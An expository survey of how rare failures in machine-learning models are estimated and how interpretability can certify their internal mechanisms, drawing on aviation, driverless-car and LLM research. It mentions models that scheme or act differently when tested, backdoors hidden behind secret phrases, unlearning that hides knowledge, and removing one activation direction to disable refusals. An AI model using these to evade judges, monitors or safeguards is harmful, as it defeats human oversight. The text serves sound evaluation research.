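Published evaluations of language models are often far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, never misgraded in 2,800 trials. By the rule of three, its true misgrading rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. The paper also cites a rate of 0.0 percent from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. To turn such a figure into a bound, a reader needs to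 know how many tests produced it.

### Rates too low to test

Engineers faced this limit long before modern machine learning. The usual target for the most critical aircraft software is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish such rates. They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take an equally infeasible amount of testing.

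Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. In a simple version of their argument, the evaluator starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *n* are also clean is

(n + 1)/(2n + 1),

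which is just over one half. A thousand years without a failure would therefore give only about an even chance of another thousand. Anyone who wants much more confidence than this has to get it from other evidence, such as a proof or knowledge of how the system works.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

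Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, have since analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. By September 2025 Waymo's published total was 127 million miles. Human drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths over that distance at the national average rate. Injuries are common enough for this to be strong evidence about them, but it is weak evidence about deaths. Waymo collected the data by carrying passengers on public roads, so this evidence could not have been available before deployment. The company's engineers also changed the software during that period.

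### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the cases that arise in use, and that every answer is graded without error.

A set of 3,000 tests might be 300 situations with ten near-copies of each. If near-copies always pass or fail together, the set provides only as much evidence as 300 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100. Hourly sepsis scores from one patient have the same problem. Engineers can also spoil a good test set by fixing each failure and rerunning the same tests, because a clean run then shows only that they fixed the failures they had already found.

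Evaluators rarely draw test cases in the same way that cases arise in use. Ashmore and colleagues note that a verification set may include cases that engineers chose deliberately. Such cases are good at exposing failures, but the failure rate on them is not the rate in use. Small changes in the input can also greatly change how often a language model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways and estimated how often each wording would get a harmful answer. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording. Even a million tests of the original wording without a failure would not have revealed this. A test set that matches current use can still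 become unrepresentative through distribution shift, and a language model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Judges make mistakes too. If a judge detects only half of all failures, 3,000 clean tests bound the failure rate at 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it never detects one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Judges also raise false alarms, which can outnumber real failures when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, a million answers produce about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, which people have to sort. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that such judges miss.

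### Why code coverage does not carry over

Engineers who test ordinary software also measure how much of the program their tests have run. If no test has reached a branch, they know they have no evidence about it and can write one that does. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires such measurements. For the most critical programs, tests must run every statement and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

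A neural network has almost no branches and applies the same multiplications and additions to every input, so one test runs all of the code. The University of York's guidance includes "test completeness" among the things to check, meaning whether the tests sufficiently exercised the model and covered its input domain, but engineers have no agreed way to measure either.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. A small set of ordinary inputs can often achieve nearly full coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposed stricter measures, including one that divides each unit's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Neither measure accounts for combinations of unit outputs, and even a small network has too many of these to test them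 all.

There is also little reason to assume that higher coverage makes a test set better. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that test sets generated for high neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and that their inputs were less natural.

Engineers can instead try to cover the operating domain. For a car, they might list ten conditions, such as weather, lighting and road type, with four values each. That gives about a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. This is worth doing, and it reveals gaps that a person can understand, such as "no tests in fog at night". But it covers only the listed conditions, and the network may behave quite differently on two foggy nights.

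### Equal scores, different behaviour

Good test results on one population also do not show how a model will behave on another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. Engineers cannot use the score to tell these models apart, so which one they get depends on chance.

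An epidemic forecast shows how this happens. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate β and recovers at a rate γ, and early cases grow at the rate β − γ. Data from the first weeks therefore reveal the difference between the two numbers but not the numbers themselves. The largest share of the population infected at one time is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β/γ.

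In an SIR epidemic model with a transmission rate β of 0.3 a day and a recovery rate γ of 0.1 a day, infections peak at 30 percent of the population. Raising β to 0.6 and γ to 0.4 leaves early growth unchanged but lowers the peak to 6 percent. Both forecasts would do equally well on held-out data from the early weeks.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in networks for photographs, medical images, text and health records. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters, among other things. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated images they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the copies differed far more than one could tell from their scores on ordinary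 images.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) had already found a more extreme case in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

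The asthma rule had a different cause, because it made the model's predictions more accurate on the hospital records. With underspecification, the data may be suitable and a good model may exist, but nothing in training favours the good model over a bad one.

D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend *stress tests* of the specific behaviour a use requires. An evaluator can compare results for different groups of patients, test on data that differ in a known way, such as images from another camera, or change one thing in an input and check the output. The hospital's check on breathing rate is an example of the last method. Training several copies with different seeds also helps, because a wide spread in their stress-test results indicates that the behaviour varies by chance in ways the ordinary score does not detect. One copy's passing a stress test is no evidence about the next copy, so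 a hospital has to repeat the test whenever it retrains its model.

Later work has shown that ordinary test scores predict performance better on some kinds of new data than on others. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared hundreds of models and found that accuracy on new data is often strongly correlated with ordinary test accuracy. The correlation was much weaker for tissue images from new hospitals. Teney and colleagues (2023) found real datasets on which models with better test scores can do worse on new data. A deployer usually cannot tell in advance which case applies.

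### Forecasting from near misses

A stress test can still miss a failure that happens only once in a million uses. Such failures are more likely to matter in language models, which choose each word partly at random and so can give many different answers to the same question. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that, at the current scale of use, events that nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent after release.

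Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses in a small test set to forecast failures in a larger one. For each question they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large *n*

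ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ c − k · ln n,

where *c* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it.

Suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in *n*. One question in 10,000 should then have a probability above about 0.2 percent, and one in 100,000 above about 1.7 percent. An evaluator who saw no failures in testing would therefore have good reason to expect some after release.

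When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes the figure was 72 percent, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. About a third of these forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Most of the misuse experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little compute, although a model could express the same information in many ways. The forecasts also rely on later questions coming from the same source as the test questions, but people trying to break a model will change their questions as they learn what works.

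### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to make the failure common, measure it there, and correct for the change. In *importance sampling*, the evaluator draws cases from an altered distribution and gives each failure *x* the weight

w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

where P(x) is the probability of *x* in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the altered distribution. If the alteration makes a particular failure 1,000 times likelier, that failure counts as one thousandth. Averaging these weights over all the draws, with zero for every case that is not a failure, gives an unbiased estimate of the normal failure rate, provided that the altered distribution can produce every kind of failure.

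In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on tiny language models of one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word or word fragment next when given various kinds of random text. To find the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, they ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, but they allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

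Another method uses the model's internal *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers. It records the final activations from the 65,000 runs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. It then counts how many of the resulting 4 billion-plus artificial activations would produce the target word. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true. On the four-layer model, the method was typically wrong by a factor of about 9, compared with about 5 for the best importance sampling method and about 14 for giving the same best guess for every word.

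Those errors make the methods look more accurate than they would be in use, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which a deployer would not have, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest words and returned an estimate of zero, while the activation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, a one in a billion event can be divided into nine steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. They conclude that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and an evaluator who fears a catastrophe may reasonably prefer one that overestimates.

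More recent methods estimate how often a larger model gives a bad answer to a fixed question. Angell and colleagues shift the model's activations to make harmful answers more common. For rates around 1 in 10,000, their estimates match those from plain sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model until the event is common. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old, small model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95 percent of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They use its activations to find unfinished answers that seem to be leading to the failure, and use more of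 their samples to continue those answers.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a safety-trained model fails by reversing the change that safety training made, going past the original model until failures are common. They measure the failure rate at that point and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. On coding tasks with an eight-billion-parameter model, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each estimate needed about 1,000 judged answers, whereas direct counting can need hundreds of thousands. On the longer tasks, the largest error was an underestimate by a factor of about 8.

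Importance sampling did much worse on some of the same tasks. In one, the altered model never wrote the faulty programs that the real model occasionally wrote, and the estimate was about 1 percent of the true rate. An evaluator would not have known, because finding the missing failures requires the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. These estimates are therefore weaker evidence than a test run with no failures that implies the same rate, because the bound from such a run follows from the rule of three. They also require access that a customer may not have. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's parameters, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method needs both versions of the model, so the developer usually has to make the estimates.

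All of these methods also need someone to specify the failure in advance, and most have to produce examples of it, which can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, although the chance that a random input has it is easy to estimate. More generally, someone can in theory plant behaviours in a model that no feasible amount of testing can find.

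An estimate made from the parameters alone would not need an example. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how a known distribution of inputs changes through each layer, without running any samples. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. But their networks were untrained, with random parameters. Extending the method to trained networks remains an open problem, and they expect it to require identifying the structure that training creates in the parameters.

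## Inspecting the mechanisms inside the network

Tests and most proofs concern a model's outputs, so they rarely settle a mechanism claim. The hospital can check whether its pneumonia score relies on a blood test being missing by changing that entry and rerunning the model, but only because the cue is an input and someone has already thought of it. An evaluator can't check whether a language model is being honest in this way, because honesty is not an input, and so needs evidence from inside the network. Researchers seek such evidence through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a trained network.

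Anyone with a copy of the network can read every parameter, record the output of every unit, and rerun the network with any of these numbers changed. Working out what the numbers mean is the hard part. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

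### Neurons, features and superposition

The obvious part to examine is a single unit, called a *neuron*. Some neurons in image networks have a clear meaning. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a car neuron that combines signals from wheel neurons with other visual cues. But in language models, Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons seemed to respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

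Their explanation was *superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern of activity across several neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a *feature*.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Treat their activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and give three features directions that are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2), c = (−1/2, −√3/2).

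To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. When only *a* is present, the readings are 1 for *a* and −1/2 for *b* and *c*. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the later layer recovers *a* exactly. When *a* and *b* are both present, the point is (1/2, √3/2), and the readings for *a* and *b* are only 1/2. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron's activation changes with all three features.

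A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the activations *x* of one layer, converts them into a much longer list *z*, and rebuilds *x* from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + d.

Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *d* to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, so most entries of *z* are zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a *sparse dictionary*. Researchers used this method to split 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

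Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the dictionary of features covers at most about 3 percent of the concepts. The dictionary also only approximates the network. Barez and colleagues list as one weakness that the features can change with the random seed used to train the autoencoder.

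Several features can work together in a circuit. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin.

Such an account is a hypothesis until somebody tests it by changing one of the parts. A researcher can set an internal value to zero (*ablation*) or replace it with the value it took on a different input (*interchange intervention*). If replacing the Texas feature with a California feature changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, that would be good evidence that the model works out the state first.

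### One attention head, from discovery to causal test

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran interchange interventions on *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. One of the models they studied was Pythia-160m, a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its developers trained it ten times, changing only the random seed.

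The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". To find the heads that carry the answer, the researchers worked through pairs of prompts:

1. Run the model on a base prompt, such as the one above.
2. Run it on a donor prompt that repeats the other name, so that the right answer is "John", and record each head's output at the last word.
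3. Run the base prompt again, but replace one head's output at the last word with the recorded one.
4. Count a success if the model now prefers "John" to "Mary".

They did this for all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In one of the ten training runs, replacing the output of a single head produced the new answer on 99.4 percent of the pairs. The rest of the network had processed only the base prompt, so the new answer must have come from that head's output. Recording the head alone could not have established this, because its output could have matched the answer without any later part using it. In that case, the replacement would have changed nothing.

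This is strong evidence that the head's output is enough to change the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how the head got the right name, which earlier layers may have determined. It also doesn't show that the head is necessary. Researchers have found that other parts of a network can take over after an ablation and keep the output the same. They call this the hydra effect.

### Checking a classifier's neurons against a clinical rule

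Testing individual heads suits a researcher with a specific question, but an inspector would prefer to check every component against the requirements, as engineers can with the parts of an aeroplane. SemanticLens, a tool from 2025, is meant to make this possible for neural networks.

SemanticLens collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and passes them to a second model, such as CLIP. CLIP learned from captioned pictures and assigns similar lists of numbers to a picture and to words that describe it. SemanticLens uses these numbers to give each neuron a position among concepts. An auditor can then type "ruler" and find the neurons closest to that word. The method works on large networks because the auditor doesn't have to look at the neurons one by one.

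Its designers used it to audit a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, against the ABCDE rule that doctors use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time). An auditor can look for neurons that match these criteria and for others that match irrelevant features, such as a ruler in the photograph. The tool also links unwanted neurons to the training images behind them, which helps the developers correct the data. Such an audit covers much of ML09 because it describes the network's parts in a doctor's vocabulary.

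Matching neurons to concepts can reveal a bad cue, but it cannot establish that the network follows the rule. Much of the network can remain unexplained, because a neuron that matches none of the auditor's phrases has no explanation. The match is based on the inputs that activate a neuron most, so it may not describe weaker activations. It also depends on CLIP, which is also a complex model and makes errors. A network that sees only one photograph cannot apply the last criterion, because a single photograph cannot show how a mole has changed. Finally, a network might have neurons for every visible criterion and still give them the wrong weight.

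### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. The paper runs an untrained version of BERT, with random parameters, on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations still show a statistically significant correlation with whether a sentence is positive or negative.

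Anyone who tests 1,000 unrelated measurements at the 5 percent level should expect about 50 false positives, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes most of them. That correction doesn't help with *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for sentiment, for example, can be highly accurate even on random networks, because "wonderful" and "dreadful" produce different activations there too, and the probe learns which word is positive. The activations distinguish the words even though the network doesn't compute their sentiment.

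Other methods fail in the same way. Sparse autoencoders have found apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and heat maps can still look plausible for a network with randomised parameters.

The paper's remedy is to repeat the analysis on networks that cannot contain the supposed mechanism, such as copies with random parameters, and check whether the trained network's result stands out from theirs. With *B* such copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. If a probe scored 85 percent on the trained network and 80 percent on the best random copy, the result would be significant, but training would account for only about five points of the score. These checks need no retraining, and several take only one run of the model, so researchers have little excuse for omitting them.

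A harder problem is that several explanations may fit equally well. The paper treats an explanation *e* as a simple model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain neuron were zero. Its average error is

L(e) = E_q[D(q(C), S_e(q))],

where *q* is a question drawn from a chosen set, q(C) is the network's true answer, S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation gives, and *D* measures the difference. The task is *identifiable* if exactly one explanation has the lowest error.

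If two neurons in a network both copy a positive input *x*, and the output is the larger of the two, setting either neuron to zero leaves the output unchanged. One researcher could report that the first neuron computes the output and another that the second does, and both explanations would be equally simple and accurate. More data of the same kind would not decide between them. Setting both neurons to zero at once would reveal the redundancy, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which parts to change together.

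The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. For an evaluator, the main danger is a failed repair. A hospital could remove the neuron that detects the word "portable" on an X-ray and later find that another neuron was supplying the same cue.

### What a mechanism claim costs

He and colleagues worked out which claims about a network's mechanisms an experiment can establish, and how many interventions this takes. Both depend on how closely a network for which the claim is false could match the one being studied.

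Let θ be the network's real mechanism and let θ′ be any mechanism for which the claim is false. An intervention of type *a* produces each possible outcome with a probability that depends on the mechanism, written P_θ^a or P_θ′^a. The *information distance* is

D* = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one outcome gives for θ over θ′. The weight w_a is the share of interventions of type *a*. The formula takes the false mechanism hardest to exclude, under the mix of interventions best at excluding it.

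If D* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If D* is positive, an experimenter who accepts an error rate of α needs on average at least

ln(1/α)/D*

interventions. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means about 300 interventions. The formula has this form because certification at the 5 percent level requires evidence of about 20 to 1 against every false mechanism, and each intervention adds only D* on average to the logarithm of that ratio.

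For the claim that a head succeeds on more than 90 percent of prompts, the nearest false mechanism is a head that succeeds on exactly 90 percent. If *p* is the head's true success rate, then

D* = p · ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/0.1).

| True success rate | D* | Fewest interventions on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4 percent (the Pythia head) | 0.082 | 37 |
| 94 percent | 0.010 | 293 |
| 91 percent | 0.0006 | About 5,200 |

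The work needed to certify a claim grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so claims that are only just true are very hard to certify.

D* can be zero for an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs. He and colleagues built two small networks with identical output probabilities for every input, although one has feedback between its units and the other is a one-way chain, so no number of input-output tests could distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so after about four. This is probably the clearest argument for giving evaluators access to a model's internals.

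He and colleagues then tried the method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that some set of at most *k* heads carries the answer to a task. Before starting, they registered each claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions it would need. They then ran interventions on fresh prompts until the evidence was strong enough. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to 45,000 interventions for each. The number fell within the predicted range 89 percent of the time, so an evaluator could plan for such an audit. The plan would also have to include finding the heads, which took 8 million interventions on stored activations, compared with 340,000 interventions for the certificates.

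Ordinary practice is much less reliable. Researchers usually estimate the success rates of many sets of heads on one batch of prompts and report the best estimate, which tends to be one that benefited from luck. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice led to the false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

The number of interventions needed to test a claim also depends on its logical form. One example is enough to show that some set of three heads is sufficient. The claim that no smaller set is sufficient is universal, so the experimenter must rule out every individual head and every pair. Ruling out all the individual heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The smallest search over pairs covered 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs but nearly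 6.3 million sets of three. If each set of three took as many interventions as a pair, ruling them all out would take about 11 million.

Models with similar accuracy can also have different circuits. Each of the ten Pythia runs completed 91 to 99 percent of the sentences about Mary and John correctly. A single head carried the answer in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The best single head succeeded on 99.4 percent of prompts in one run but 23.6 percent in another.

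Circuits also change during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent while the best head's success rate fell from 93 to 29 percent. A certificate therefore applies only to one set of parameters, and a developer who updates the model may invalidate it even if the test score doesn't visibly change.

### The dispute over how far inspection can go

In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and compared the result to a medical scan. He cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This was encouraging, but those teams knew there was a flaw to find.

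*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved by the end of 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to work aimed directly at solving safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. The team had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Lindsey attributes the change more to urgency than to failure. Newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so people learn less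 from reading what they write. Amodei's 2027 goal for Anthropic does not strictly require a full understanding of a model, but the company no longer makes that understanding its priority.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, made the optimistic case in October 2026. Cammarata had helped to establish the view that neurons are tangled, but now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence. The most famous tangled neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

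Cammarata believes that many neurons in language models start with one meaning and then extend it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two *poles*. About 90 percent of the poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet explained.

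Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether the audit includes weak activations. This is a weakness because an inventive analyst can find something in common between almost any two pictures. A label is therefore of little value until someone has used it to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests at Goodfire on a newer Qwen model. An AI judge given only a neuron's description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was easy, because the comparison was with random text, which seldom has anything to do with the description. Where a neuron was highly active, simulating it from its description achieved 73 percent of the best possible repair of the damage caused by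 removing it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

They also found that each prediction depends on few neurons. This model sends each word fragment, or *token*, to a few specialised subnetworks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining one word from the largest model would require combining hundreds of thousands of labels.

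The size of that task helps explain why experts' estimates are so far apart. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons compute together. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

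Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provide some independent support for Cammarata in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the word "John" in two unrelated answers, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John, so an auditor who relied on such descriptions would miss what the neuron does.

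In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. Inspection can add to testing here because a model that hides knowledge may give the same answers in a test as a model that has lost it.

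### From certified parts to the whole network

The mechanisms that He and colleagues certified include how language models refuse harmful requests. In the five models that refused most such requests, they needed only 120 to 200 queries to certify that removing a single direction from the activations stops most refusals. These models had refused 65 to 91 percent of 572 harmful requests, and without that direction they refused at most 1.4 percent. A developer can learn from this how easily someone with the parameters could disable the safeguard. But the claim does not specify which requests activate the direction in normal use. If an unusual wording failed to activate it, the model might answer a harmful request even though the certificate was correct.

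Combining certified parts makes the gaps larger. A circuit that passes a 90 percent threshold may fail to account for 10 percent of the prompts. If a computation has ten steps, each with such a circuit, and the failures are independent, the circuits together account for only about 35 percent of cases. The compact proofs of small transformers weakened similarly as small errors accumulated. Some certificates will also be wrong. He and colleagues limit the expected share of false claims among the 220 to 5.1 percent, or about 11 claims. That many false claims would matter a great deal to a safety case that needed all 220 to be true.

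The parts of a network can also affect one another. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits that interact in complex ways, and even one million circuits form about 500 billion pairs. An experiment on one circuit leaves the others in whatever states the experiment's prompts produce, so it gives little evidence about what happens when a different prompt activates an unusual combination of circuits.

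A full account would also have to establish that it omits no important mechanism. This is a universal claim, like the claim that no smaller circuit is enough, but it covers all of the model's behaviours rather than one task. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reminds Goodfire that one of the original hopes for interpretability was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. Neuron descriptions and circuit tests both start from prompts that somebody chose. If a hidden behaviour depends on a secret phrase, its circuit may stay inactive on all of those prompts, and the auditor would have no reason to make a claim about it.

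## Assessing a general-purpose language model before release

The people who check a pneumonia score know that it will receive 46 values about one patient, and they know what it should predict. Nobody can list all the inputs and tasks of a general-purpose language model. The same model may answer a question about drug doses, draft a contract, and spend a night rewriting a company's software with access to its files. A prompt of only 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Most of these are gibberish, but nobody can describe the rest or estimate how often each will occur, and users invent new tasks after the release. Evaluators therefore cannot draw their tests from a fully specified operating domain.

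Developers respond by making claims about a model's *dispositions*, meaning what it tends to do in a certain kind of situation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities.

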